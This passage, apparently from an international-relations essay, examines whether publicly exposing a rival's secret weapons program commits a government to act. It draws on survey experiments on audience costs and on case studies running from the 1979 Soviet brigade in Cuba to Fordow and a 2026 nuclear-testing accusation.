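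In the first experiment, support for an airstrike was 22 percent lower after a denial, and support for war was 19 percent lower. Bloch and McManus estimated that reduced certainty about Iran's guilt accounted for 32 percent of the overall fall in support for escalation, weaker concern for American reputation for 22 percent, and a weaker sense of insult for 10 percent. So some people wanted a milder response because they doubted the evidence, while others seem to have felt less need to respond to an attacker that had not openly defied the United States.

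The third experiment is the closest of the three to exposure because its evidence included satellite imagery released by the American government. The denial had a smaller effect there. The result fell short of the standard Bloch and McManus had set in advance, and they call it weak evidence. Comparing it with the first experiment is also a little risky because the two used different respondents, surveyed ten months apart. Pischedda and Cheon had earlier found no significant effect. In their scenario, an explosion hit a NATO base. American support for an airstrike or a war against Russia was about the same whether Russia admitted or denied responsibility.

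If denials do reduce the demand for action, a government commits itself further by publishing stronger evidence, because its inaction is harder to excuse when the rival has no hope of denying the program. A government that withholds its intercepts to protect a source leaves more room for denial, so the public would probably punish it less for doing nothing. Those who favor tying a government's hands might see this as a reason to publish more, while a government that only wanted to embarrass the rival might prefer to leave some doubt.

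The scenario limits how far these results apply to a secret program. Respondents were deciding how to answer an attack that had already sunk American ships. A program that has not yet hurt anybody calls for prevention instead of retaliation, and voters may be slower to support prevention. They may also feel less insulted by a rival building something on its own territory than by an attack. Because every respondent knew about the attack, these experiments measure how much action people want when they know about a danger, but not how severely they would punish a leader who refused to act.

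The public may also learn of a secret program from private organizations, which can use commercial satellite images to check official claims or reveal activities that governments have not acknowledged. In survey experiments, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021, *Private Eyes in the Sky*) found that such images shift public opinion and, depending on what they show, strengthen or weaken the effect of what the government says.

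If a satellite company's images confirmed a government's disclosure, the rival would find it harder to deny the program, and the government would find it harder to do nothing. If the images showed an empty site, the government would face less pressure to act but would lose some credibility.

### Looking for punishment in real crises

Snyder and Borghard doubt that survey answers tell us much about politics. Survey respondents read about a broken threat and answer questions about it immediately, whereas in a real crisis the news contains many other things. They therefore looked for audience costs in crises after 1945, focusing on cases that seemed favorable to the theory, and found hardly any.

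One of their four reasons is that leaders avoid threats that leave them no way out. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, in a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises, found no threat that created a commitment where none had existed. Leaders usually left the time, place and nature of their response vague. When they did issue clear ultimatums, they were almost always already ready to fight.

The second reason is that voters care more about the results of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. The third is that voters care about national honor whether or not anyone has made a threat. The fourth is that authoritarian leaders who are threatened do not think about the threatener's voters in the way the theory requires.

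The Suez crisis of 1956 is their clearest test of whether voters mind a retreat. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalized the Suez Canal. Britain and France gave Egypt twelve hours to pull its forces back from the canal and let British and French troops in, and promised to intervene with as much force as necessary if it refused. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force. They accepted a ceasefire within days, after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

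In September, 49 percent of British voters opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 percent approved. At the start of November, 44 percent thought the military action was wrong and 37 percent thought it was right. Yet a few days after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. In December, 53 percent said he had been right to accept the ceasefire, and only 34 percent thought the operation should have continued. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, though some hawks in his party may have encouraged him to go, and the Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Guy Mollet as head of the government rose from 29 percent before the crisis to 39 percent the following March.

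A leader who had exposed a rival's program to a public like this could expect almost no punishment for leaving it alone, so exposure would not change the decision whether to act. Suez is a stronger test than a case of exposure would be, because Eden and Mollet had issued a public ultimatum with a deadline.

By contrast, voters rallied to President Jimmy Carter early in the Iran hostage crisis, even though he at first rejected using force to free the hostages. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on November 4, 1979, and Carter warned of grave consequences if Iran harmed the hostages or put them on trial. His approval rating rose from 32 percent to 61 percent by early December, and large majorities opposed both a rescue attempt and bombing Iran's main oil terminal.

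The support did not last. In December, 47 percent of Americans thought Carter had not been tough enough. In January, 58 percent said he should have taken stronger action, and by March the figure was 60 percent. The polls asked somewhat different questions, so the changes between them are approximate. Also in March, 49 percent judged his handling of the crisis a failure and 33 percent a success. By April, officials felt the public was losing patience. Carter broke off diplomatic relations, imposed a full embargo and threatened military action. A rescue mission failed later that month, and he lost the election in November.

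Snyder and Borghard count this as evidence against audience costs, because voters were angry about the policy and had turned hawkish before Carter made the threats he failed to carry out. But that anger is very close to an inaction cost. Voters knew that Iran was holding the hostages, and they increasingly held it against the president that he seemed unable to do anything about it.

The polls also bear on the earlier objection that an inaction cost, unlike an audience cost, may soon stop growing. Carter polled best in the first weeks of the hostage crisis, and the pressure on him built over months. If exposure followed this pattern, a government that disclosed a secret program might see a surge of support, take it as permission to wait, and later find that waiting had become much more damaging. But a secret program may not hold the public's attention as the hostages did. They were fellow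 citizens with families at home, and every day of their captivity reminded the public that Carter had not freed them.

Snyder and Borghard's findings therefore weaken the claim that voters will punish an exposing government for inconsistency more than the claim that they will punish it for passivity. Voters may still punish passivity, at least if they want a tougher policy, as Americans did by 1980 and most British voters in 1956 did not.

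The historian Marc Trachtenberg also found little evidence, in a 2012 study of about a dozen great-power crises, that audience costs had played a crucial part in any of them. The Cuban missile crisis is an awkward case for the theory because Fearon used Kennedy's televised speech as an example of a leader tying his hands. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) summarizes Trachtenberg's account as saying that Khrushchev did not seriously consider American domestic politics. The prospect of punishment by voters cannot make a threat more credible to a rival who is not thinking about those voters.

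Takei and his co-authors tested whether people in a threatened country expect the other side's public to punish a retreat. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,404 Americans about a dispute over an American base. A country either threatened to remove the base by force or made no threat, then did nothing. Respondents thought the foreign leader's approval at home would be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after no threat. They expected about the same drop in a democracy (27.1 points) as in a dictatorship (30.0). The threats also made an attack seem more likely, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship.

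So ordinary people can grasp the idea of an audience cost. But Takei and colleagues asked members of the public, and the skeptics' complaint is about leaders like Khrushchev and Nasser, who were preoccupied with other matters. Nasser did pay attention to British opinion in 1956. According to one of his advisers, he watched films of an antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square and dropped his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. The opposition he saw among the British public made Eden's threat less credible to him. A rival whose program has been exposed could likewise study opinion in the exposing government's country, and if the public there seemed indifferent, it could conclude that it was safe to continue.

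### The punishments that never happen

Supporters of audience cost theory argue that historians may find few leaders punished for empty threats because leaders who expect severe punishment do not make them. Kenneth Schultz, who set out this problem in 2001, concluded that the higher audience costs are, the less likely anyone is to observe them.

The same problem affects exposure. Suppose three governments have each discovered a rival's program. Each would lose 50 by leaving it alone and 80 by acting, and would gain 10 in sympathy from allies by publishing. The penalty for publishing and then doing nothing is 2 for the first government, 18 for the second and 40 for the third, an average of 20. If they published and did nothing, the first would lose 42 in total and the second 58. The third would lose 80, so it would act instead and lose 70. Only the first does better by publishing than by staying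 silent and losing 50, so only the first publishes. A historian of past disclosures would see that one case and conclude that voters barely punish inaction, although the average penalty is ten times as large.

The penalty also doesn't appear in polls when a government would be punished heavily for inaction but would lose little by acting. Such a government publishes and then acts, so voters have no inaction to punish. In both cases, the penalty still influences what governments do.

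Snyder and Borghard accept that selection matters but think the argument goes too far. A leader ties his hands by accepting a risk of punishment, so the tactic has no effect if the risk is never real. Leaders also sometimes fail to carry out their threats, as Eden and Mollet did, so historians can see what follows. This reply has some force, but leaders who expect lenient voters are more likely to risk backing down, and Eden's voters were lenient.

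Statistical studies face a related difficulty. Some researchers have tested whether democracies tend to win disputes, on the theory that voters make a democracy's threats more believable. But democracies may win because they choose their targets better, or because their open politics show that the country is united. Downes and Sechser found in 2010 that the standard databases used in much of this work consist largely of cases in which nobody made a relevant threat.

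In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) tried to account for selection by building it into their estimates. In their model, two governments choose each month between peaceful, crisis-level and warlike actions, and each considers how the other will respond in later months. A country incurs an audience cost if it de-escalates a dispute while its opponent keeps going. The researchers fitted the model to monthly records of 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007 to estimate the audience costs that would best explain how often each country started disputes and how often it backed down.

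They estimated an audience cost for each of 125 countries. Backing down came out as a loss in every country, although the method allowed it to be a benefit. Audience costs were larger on average in democracies than in autocracies, and were associated with a free press. Increasing a country's audience cost made it less likely to back down in 78 percent of cases, counting each country in a pair separately, and made its opponent more likely to back down in 75 percent. It also made the country more likely to start disputes in 81 percent of cases, because it could expect the opponent to yield. But opponents became so much more careful not to provoke the country that the long-run chance of peace rose in 65 percent of cases.

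These estimates are the best available answer to the claim that audience costs hardly exist outside questionnaires, but they depend on the model being roughly right. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco count any case in which a leader de-escalates before the opponent does, whether or not the leader had threatened anything, so their figures may combine punishment for leaders breaking their word with punishment for weakness. The combined figures are still useful in one respect, because a government that exposes a rival's program could face either kind of punishment. But the data record military threats, displays and attacks, so a government that published photographs of a laboratory and did nothing else would not count as having entered a dispute.

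Governments mostly publish intelligence about long-standing rivals, and voters may be lenient in those cases. The researchers found that countries with such rivals tended to have smaller audience costs. Democracies with rivals had costs about as large as those of autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader, such as China. South Korea, India and Israel all had costs that were moderate for a democracy. The researchers suggest that voters who live with a permanent threat give their leaders more freedom to avoid a war. These voters may also be used to alarming news about the rival from earlier disclosures.

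### An experiment on exposure alone

None of these experiments varies exposure alone. Tomz and his successors varied threats, but the public always knew about the danger. Bloch and McManus varied what the accused state said, and Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos studied disclosure by private organizations. To find out whether exposure commits a government, researchers would have to vary independently whether the government publishes its intelligence, whether it makes a threat, and whether it then acts.

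Each factor has two values, so there would be eight groups. In the silent groups, the government has discovered a rival's program and told nobody. It can still threaten in general terms, by warning that it will not tolerate programs of this kind, without revealing that it has found one. Respondents in the silent groups who see no action would read only about this warning or about unrelated news. If the silent government acts openly, respondents learn of the program when the government explains the attack. All respondents would then rate the leader.

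The following approval ratings are invented to show how a researcher would read the results.

| What the government did first | Approval if it does nothing | Approval if it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed silent, no threat | 50% | 44% |
| Stayed silent, made a threat | 50% | 46% |
| Published, no threat | 42% | 46% |
| Published and made a threat | 34% | 47% |

Without a threat, publishing lowers approval for inaction by 8 points and raises approval for action by 2. What matters for commitment is the combined effect, a 10-point rise in approval for action relative to inaction. If publishing had lowered both ratings by 8 points, voters would have disliked the disclosure, but the government would have had no new reason to act. Researchers who tested only passive governments couldn't tell these cases apart, because approval for inaction falls by 8 points in both.

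In this table of invented results, the threat does not lower approval of a government that stays silent about the program and fails to act, because voters do not know that the rival has crossed the line. Once the program is public, the same threat lowers approval for inaction by a further 8 points, from 42 to 34. Half of the 16-point penalty for publishing, threatening and doing nothing would therefore remain even if officials made no threat.

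Two further groups would test whether the 8 points without a threat are an inaction cost. In both, a newspaper would break the story, as in the earlier thought experiment. The government would have known about the program all along in one group and would have just found out in the other. If voters were harsher on the government that had kept the secret, that would mean they punish silence itself.

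The experiment would have to be larger than most. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point shift like the one in the table, researchers would need roughly 800 respondents in each group, or more than 6,000 across all eight. Levy's groups had about 370 people each. With groups that size, researchers could reliably detect only shifts of about 15 points or more.

Researchers would also need to survey the same people more than once. A single survey could show that voters disapprove of a government that has published evidence and done nothing, but not whether their disapproval grows, as it did with Carter, or fades as they lose interest. Researchers could interview respondents again over several weeks, giving only some of them news of the rival's progress in between. This would help to show whether exposing the program gradually commits a government to act or only brings it brief disapproval.

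## What exposure did to the discloser's choices in past cases

Past disclosures are an imperfect substitute for that experiment, because governments choose how to combine publication, threats and action, and the cases with good records tend to be the famous ones. But unlike survey answers, the records can show, for example, which responses officials had ready when they went public and whether they thought their own words had left them a choice.

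### The Soviet brigade in Cuba

In the summer of 1979 Jimmy Carter needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited long-range nuclear weapons. That spring his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had ordered a review of intelligence on Soviet military activity in Cuba. In *The Stupidity of "Intelligence"*, Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA, recalls that in early July the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, came up with something "old but new": a conclusion already in its files that the Soviet troops in Cuba included a unit designated a brigade. In *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter*, he traced the first ambiguous references to a brigade to 1975.

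Carter had already taken a public position that might apply to such a unit. In 1978, at the request of Senator Richard Stone of Florida, he committed the United States to opposing Soviet military bases in the Western Hemisphere. A Senate aide then told Stone that the Soviet Union had recently been building up combat troops in Cuba, and on July 17, 1979, Stone raised the subject at a hearing on the treaty. Oberdorfer (1979), in *Cuban Crisis Mishandled, Insiders and Outsiders Agree*, describes how defense and intelligence officials briefed senators in secret that afternoon and drafted a reassuring public statement on the spot, reporting no evidence of a substantial increase in the Soviet military presence.

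According to a note in the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordinating Committee Meeting*, an aide to Senator Jesse Helms leaked the story to ABC News, which broadcast it on July 20 along with the administration's denials. In *Letter From Senator Richard Stone to President Carter*, Stone reminded the president of his commitment and asked him to get the Soviet command structure removed. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance replied that there was no evidence of a substantial increase or of a Soviet base. For six weeks the story was in the news, officials played it down, and there was no crisis.

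In August American satellites photographed the Soviet troops on maneuvers near Havana with tanks and artillery. On August 22 CIA analysts described the unit as a "Soviet combat brigade." They used the word "combat" to distinguish it from a training unit, and Oberdorfer found no sign that anyone had considered how alarming the word would sound. Second-level officials thought the brigade had developed gradually and hoped to put off any major action until Congress and their superiors returned from vacation. Then, on August 30, the magazine *Aviation Week* asked the government about Soviet combat troops in Cuba and said it was about to go to press. The magazine was bluffing, and its next issue did not mention the brigade. But officials believed it and hurriedly telephoned eight senior members of Congress.

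One of them was Frank Church, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to History News Network, he faced an election in 1980 and worried about looking soft on the Soviet threat. He told Vance that he would make a statement, but not what it would say. That evening he called reporters to his home in Boise, Idaho, and announced that the government had confirmed the brigade's presence. *Standoff in Cuba* quotes him demanding the "immediate withdrawal of all Russian combat troops from Cuba." A week later he said there was "no likelihood whatever" that the Senate would pass SALT II while the brigade remained.

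The administration had not chosen to publish the information, so Church's announcement was not quite an exposure in the sense used here. But officials had given him the information, and they confirmed it publicly after he spoke. Carter had to answer for a disclosure that included a demand he had not made, and he had no response ready.

### "Not acceptable"

Carter's advisers thought the Soviet Union would refuse to withdraw the brigade, so on September 4 they decided to say that the status quo was unacceptable, which was vaguer than Church's demand. Vance used the phrase the next day. In the published text of his *Press Conference* (1979), he also said that the unit had been in Cuba since at least the mid-1970s, that it had no ships or aircraft to mount an assault, and that no understanding with Moscow covered it. When a reporter suggested that the Soviets had done nothing special in the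 last year or two, Vance agreed.

Carter had written on a memo, reproduced in Brzezinski's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that any anti-Soviet rhetoric should be toned down. But in his September 7 remarks, *Soviet Combat Troops in Cuba* (Carter 1979), he repeated that "this status quo is not acceptable" while asking the country for calm and a sense of proportion.

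The phrase named no response or deadline, but Carter had objected to something that already existed. Unless the Soviet Union changed it, he would appear to be failing from the day he spoke. A leader who draws a red line does not have this problem while the rival stays behind it. After a private briefing on the day of the press conference, a senator friendly to the administration warned Vance that the phrase implied the administration could do something about the brigade, and that people would see a failure if it did not.

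Vance could not begin serious talks until the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, returned from Moscow, where both his parents were dying. Dobrynin asked whether the brigade threatened the United States and whether it violated any earlier understanding. The Americans answered no to both. According to The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America*, Vance met Dobrynin five times and the Soviet foreign minister twice. Moscow insisted throughout that the unit was there only to train Cubans.

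Soviet leaders don't seem to have felt much pressure. In the *Minutes of CPSU CC Politburo Meeting, 27 September 1979* (1979), Leonid Brezhnev tells his colleagues that Carter has appealed to them again over the hotline about a story the Americans "have dreamed up." The meeting was secret, so he was not performing for the public, though he may have been performing for his colleagues.

The fullest record of how the Americans reasoned is the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a National Security Council Meeting*, from September 17. Vance proposed asking the Soviets to abolish the brigade's headquarters, stop its field exercises and remove its combat equipment. Everyone expected to need a plan in case the Soviets refused. Vice President Walter Mondale, Vance and Lloyd Cutler, who was managing the treaty's passage, noted that the administration had called the brigade's presence unacceptable,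 and argued that if the Soviets refused to change the situation, the United States had to change it itself. They suggested increasing surveillance of Cuba and sending ground troops to the American naval base at Guantanamo, after which the administration could tell the Senate that it had put things right.

Brzezinski and Defense Secretary Harold Brown thought the public would dismiss this as cosmetic. They wanted a wider response, including a larger defense budget and more forces in the Indian Ocean. Carter, who had just visited several Southern states, said Americans were demanding action and would give him no more than a couple of weeks. He ordered a review of 12 possible measures, among them renewed spy flights, draft registration, more sales to China and a delay in the Senate's vote on the treaty.

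None of the 12 was an attack on the brigade. The Press' *Carter team sets line on Cuba brigade* (1979) reported that Sol Linowitz, one of the elder statesmen whom Carter consulted at the end of the month, had hinted that the president had ruled out any military response. The officials at the September meeting treated their own words as a commitment, but the phrase had not specified what had to change, so they could look for an easy step that would count as meeting it.

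### Carter's retreat and SALT II

On October 1, in a televised address, *Peace and National Security* (Carter 1979), the president announced that he would settle for Soviet assurances that the unit was a training center and would remain one. He said he would not rely on these alone, and promised more surveillance, a new military headquarters in Florida, regular exercises in the Caribbean and economic aid for the region. He said the greatest danger to American security was a breakdown of the effort to keep the peace, not the two or three thousand Soviet troops. He again asked the Senate to approve SALT II.

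In press clippings in the CIA's *(Sanitized) Newspaper Articles*, Senator S. I. Hayakawa of California accused Carter of accepting a status quo that he had called unacceptable. Hayakawa wanted the Senate to suspend discussion of the treaty until the troops left. The Senate Republican leader, Howard Baker, said Carter had done nothing to alter the situation in Cuba. Hayakawa was accusing Carter of inconsistency, but Baker's complaint was about inaction, and he could have made it even if Carter had never called the status quo unacceptable. Both men were Republicans, so it is hard to tell how much of their criticism came from anger and how much from political opportunity.

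The effect on voters is even harder to determine. Carter's approval rating was 32 percent when the Iran hostage crisis began five weeks after the speech, but it had been about as low in early summer, before most people had heard of the brigade.

The damage to the treaty is easier to see. Church held up the committee's work on it in September. On October 11 he proposed that the Senate make its approval conditional on the president affirming that Soviet forces in Cuba had no combat role. This was much less than the immediate withdrawal he had demanded in August, and Carter could satisfy it without getting any Soviet soldiers out of Cuba. The committee endorsed the treaty in November by nine votes to six. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December. In January Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and the Senate never voted on it.

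Turner says the dispute over the Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the SALT II treaty and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended its chances. That seems fair, though nobody can know whether 67 senators would have voted for the treaty in the autumn of 1979. Carter lost time over the brigade, and the invasion came before the Senate had voted.

The brigade stayed where it was. In February 1980 it held another exercise, although American officials had told Dobrynin not to hold any. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, Brzezinski says they had expected the Soviets to stop, Vance says nothing has changed, and Cutler worries about the condition that Church had put on the record. Soon afterwards the State Department gave reporters a statement calling the maneuvers "another of their periodic training exercises." The government had disclosed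 much the same fact as in August, but this time it did not call anything unacceptable, and the disclosure did not set off another crisis.

### The Syrian reactor

Twenty-eight years later another administration planned to expose a secret program and then decided not to. In March 2007 agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a house in Vienna and copied files from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Makovsky (2012) reports in *The Silent Strike* that they obtained about three dozen photographs of a nuclear reactor under construction in the Syrian desert, with North Korean workers at the site. The reactor was nearly finished, and the Hudson Institute's *Red Light Green Light* explains that bombing it after the Syrians loaded the fuel could spread radioactive material into the Euphrates.

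Israel shared the discovery with Washington that spring. Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser to George W. Bush, took notes at the meetings that followed. The officials soon ruled out destroying the reactor covertly because nobody could think how to get enough explosives to it without a military attack. According to Abrams's *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (2013), they also planned how to expose it. The United States would present the evidence at a dramatic session of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board in Vienna and demand that Syria halt work and admit inspectors immediately. If Syria refused, Washington would go to the United Nations Security Council, and if that failed, it could in theory still bomb the reactor.

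Bush chose diplomacy in July. According to Makovsky, he decided to send an envoy to Bashar al-Assad with an ultimatum to begin dismantling the reactor under the supervision of the Security Council's five permanent members. The accounts differ over whether the ultimatum or the public session was to come first. An official at the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) also described a mix of diplomacy and the threat of force to get the reactor dismantled or permanently disabled.

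One of Bush's reasons was the quality of the evidence. The CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because it had not found the other parts of one, such as a plant for extracting plutonium. Bush expected the words "low confidence" to leak if he ordered an attack, which would have been embarrassing after Iraq.

This plan for exposure looked well prepared, with a precise demand, a sequence of further steps and force in reserve, but Abrams thought the military option was an illusion. He argued that once Syria knew it had been caught, it could build a kindergarten beside the reactor or use human shields in some other way. Makovsky adds that it could have brought in antiaircraft weapons or stalled until the reactor was running. On this view, publication would have made attacking so much worse that doing nothing became the better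 choice, as in the running example when the cost of acting rises to 75. It therefore would not have committed the United States to attack.

Abrams wanted Israel to bomb the reactor and found the diplomatic plan "faintly ridiculous," so he is not a neutral witness. Syria could not have moved a reactor, and nobody knows whether Assad would have resisted an ultimatum backed by the evidence and by all five permanent members of the Security Council. Years later Bush told Abrams that he did not think he had been wrong. The point about stalling is the hardest to rebut, because Syria needed only months and a dispute at the United Nations could easily have lasted that long.

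Bush told Prime Minister Ehud Olmert of his decision on July 13. Abrams recalls Olmert replying at once that Israel could not accept it and would act alone. In Bush's memoir, however, Olmert first asked him to bomb the site. Either way, an American exposure would have removed the surprise Israel needed, so the United States would have closed off its ally's options as well as its own. Bush gave way and, according to a Daily Alert summary of Abrams's account, told his staff to abandon the diplomatic plans and keep absolutely silent.

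### Silence after the strike

Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly after midnight on September 6, and Israel then said nothing about it. Psychologists who had studied Assad for the Israeli army thought he might not retaliate if Israel did not corner him by publicly claiming credit. Israeli officials called this giving him a "zone of denial." A similar bargain had kept Soviet pilots over Korea out of the news, but this time the secret covered an attack as well as a program.

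Other governments helped keep the matter secret. Israel briefed Egypt and Jordan and urged their leaders not to comment. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to reveal North Korea's part in the project, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, who was negotiating with North Korea about its own weapons, persuaded Bush to respect Israel's request for silence. Syria announced that its air defenses had driven off Israeli planes and that the planes had dropped munitions in a deserted area.

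Assad did not retaliate. He may have had no appetite for a fight even without the silence, since he had also stayed out of Israel's war with Hezbollah the year before. He also told the BBC within a month that Israel had bombed an unused military building. But Andrew Tabler, a Syria expert who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that Syrians believed the regime and found it implausible that Assad had secretly built a reactor or that Israel had demolished one. As long as Assad could deny that the reactor had existed, he had little public humiliation to avenge.

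Washington published the evidence on April 24, 2008, more than seven months after the strike. An official said at the briefing that Syria might have felt great pressure to retaliate if the facts had come out earlier, but that this risk had receded. Officials hoped that publishing the evidence would push North Korea to account for its nuclear activities, strengthen the case against Iran and help persuade other countries to press Syria. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) demanded that Syria "come clean before the world." The exposure could not commit anyone to attack the reactor, because the reactor no longer existed. Syria cleared the site before letting inspectors visit for a single day that June, and it continued to deny the allegations.

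The "low confidence" judgment came out at the briefing, and reporters returned to it repeatedly. If Bush had published the intelligence before the strike, Syria's friends on the Security Council could have pressed the same point.

Staying silent also caused the administration problems with Congress. It had told only 22 members about the reactor in the autumn, and Robinson, in *US Lawmakers Discuss North Korea's Possible Nuclear Ties to Syria*, reports that others were frustrated at having to wait so long. They were complaining about an operation that had succeeded, and Congress would have had a much more serious complaint if Bush had said nothing and the reactor had started up.

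### Fordow

The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria* argues that this approach could not work against Iran, because the world already knew about the Iranian nuclear program. It knew partly because of an earlier exposure. On September 25, 2009, Barack Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown announced in Pittsburgh that Iran had been secretly building a uranium enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom for several years. Western intelligence services had been watching the plant for some time. Iran had apparently realized this, and four days before the announcement it sent the International Atomic Energy Agency a short letter admitting the plant existed.

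The three leaders had a demand and a response ready. They called on Iran to let inspectors in and cooperate with negotiators. Sarkozy said sanctions would have to follow if Iran's leaders had not changed course by December. Obama said he preferred diplomacy but would not rule anything out.

Inspectors visited Fordow in October, but the broader talks failed. The Security Council imposed new sanctions in June 2010, and Congress added tougher American ones within weeks, by margins that left Obama little chance of stopping them. So the threat was carried out about six months late. The three governments had been willing to carry it out before they exposed the site, and they already had sanctions against Iran to build on.

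Nobody bombed Fordow for nearly 16 years after the announcement in Pittsburgh. Iran stopped enriching uranium there under a 2015 agreement, but Donald Trump left the agreement in 2018 and Iran resumed enrichment the following year. By June 2025 Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. American bombers attacked the plant that month, days after Israel had gone to war with Iran. Three changes of president, the 2015 agreement and the war came between the announcement and the attack, and any of them explains the attack better than the announcement does.

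### The INF accusation

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. In 2013 American officials told Russia privately that they believed it had tested a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it. By law the president has to send Congress a report on arms control compliance every year, which made it awkward to keep avoiding the subject. In the July 2014 report, the State Department publicly declared that Russia was in violation, but gave few details and did not name the missile. Washington asked Russia to return to compliance but attached no deadline or specific penalty.

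The Obama administration considered a range of responses but took no public action, and members of Congress complained for years about the delay. In 2017 Congress authorized money for research on an American missile of the banned type. The treaty allowed such research as long as nobody tested or built the missile. That December the Trump administration announced its own economic and military measures. In October 2018 Trump said the United States would leave the treaty. Two months later his administration gave Russia 60 days to comply, and in August 2019 it completed the withdrawal.

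This was a real response, but it came five years late and from a different president, and it ended the treaty without eliminating the missile. Trump also complained that the treaty left China free to build such weapons, so he might have wanted to leave even if Russia had complied. But the accusation gave him a legal and diplomatic case for leaving that he would otherwise have lacked, and NATO's other members endorsed it.

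### Cyber intrusions

Governments now routinely expose foreign hackers. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with stealing commercial secrets, knowing that China was unlikely to hand them over. That December it blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures. Obama promised a proportional response and two weeks later imposed sanctions on three organizations and ten individuals. In October 2016 American intelligence agencies accused Russia of directing the theft of emails to interfere in the presidential election. Obama expelled 35 Russian officials in late December, after the election.

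Exposure has sometimes led to even less action. In July 2021 the United States, the European Union, NATO and several other governments jointly criticized China over hacks of Microsoft's Exchange email software. The US government charged four Chinese nationals over a separate hacking campaign but announced no sanctions. Reporters asked why, but the government suffered no obvious political damage.

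If exposure alone made inaction very damaging politically, a government that announced intrusions year after year without visibly responding would suffer that damage constantly. The damage may be limited because an intrusion is usually over, or at least discovered, by the time officials announce it, so the public is not watching a danger grow. Voters may also have got used to the announcements, or the government may be retaliating in secret, which outsiders would mistake for doing nothing.

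### The accusation of Chinese nuclear testing

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear explosions, including one on June 22, 2020, and had hidden them by muffling the seismic waves. China denied it. The head of the organization that monitors the nuclear test ban said its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. When American officials later pointed to a small seismic event recorded in Kazakhstan, the organization said it could not determine the cause from the data.

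The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons had expired the day before, and DiNanno used the accusation to argue for a new agreement that would include China. He did not threaten to punish China for the alleged test. In October 2025, Trump had told the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. If the United States does test, the accusation will have helped justify a decision made before it. Independent monitors could not confirm the charge, so doing little about it would not make Washington look as though it had ignored a proven danger.

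### Threats, exposure and legislators

The table compares the cases. The last column covers only public signs of political damage, so it may miss some of it.

| Case | Demand or threat | Response ready at publication | What followed | Price at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet brigade, 1979 | Church demanded withdrawal; Carter called the status quo unacceptable | None | Carter accepted assurances and took minor military steps | Attacks in the Senate; delay to SALT II |
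| Syrian reactor, 2007–08 | After the strike, a demand that Syria explain itself | None needed; Israel had destroyed the reactor | One day of inspections | Complaints in Congress about secrecy |
| Fordow, 2009 | Admit inspectors and change course or face sanctions | More sanctions | Sanctions in 2010; bombing in 2025 | Pressure in Congress for tougher sanctions |
| INF Treaty, 2014 | Return to compliance | None announced | American withdrawal in 2019 | Years of criticism in Congress |
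| Cyber intrusions, since 2014 | Usually a call to stop | Often criminal charges or sanctions | Charges, sanctions, expulsions or only words | Little |
| Chinese testing, 2026 | Call for a new arms agreement | Trump's earlier order to test | A dispute over the evidence | None obvious in the first weeks |

Exposure alone seems to have bound governments only weakly. Officials told the public about hostile acts in the cyber attributions and the INF report, and could still wait or choose a mild response. The disclosure about the brigade in September 1979 produced a crisis, but a similar disclosure about it in February 1980 did not. The comparison is imperfect because by February the hostages in Tehran and the war in Afghanistan were taking up most of the attention, and the brigade was no longer news.

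Threats affected governments' choices more than exposure alone did. At the September 17 meeting, officials argued that they had to act because the government had used the word "unacceptable". This is the clearest sign in any of these records of a government feeling bound by what it had said. But the word committed them only to some kind of action, which could fall short of removing the brigade. Sarkozy's threat of sanctions was more specific, and the governments largely carried it out, probably because they had chosen a penalty they were ready to impose.

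Carter's main problem was the Senate, where he needed 67 votes for SALT II. Senator Frank Church could hold up the treaty until Carter dealt with the Soviet brigade in Cuba. Time's *The Storm over Cuba* noted that many key senators also faced difficult re-election campaigns. Congress had no comparable leverage over Bush in April 2008, since Israel had destroyed the Syrian reactor by then. On the INF Treaty, Congress could complain and set money aside, but it could not make Obama withdraw.

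Legislators could also reduce the pressure they had created, and a president can bargain with them in a way he cannot with millions of disappointed voters. In October, Church asked for a presidential assurance instead of a withdrawal, so Carter had to do less.

The three influences were not fully separate. Church made his demand because officials had confirmed the brigade to him and he feared what voters would do if he seemed weak. Carter chose his phrase to avoid endorsing Church's demand. Without the exposure, neither statement would have come when it did. At most, the case suggests that exposure started the trouble and the Senate's power over the treaty made it damaging.

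### What so few cases cannot show

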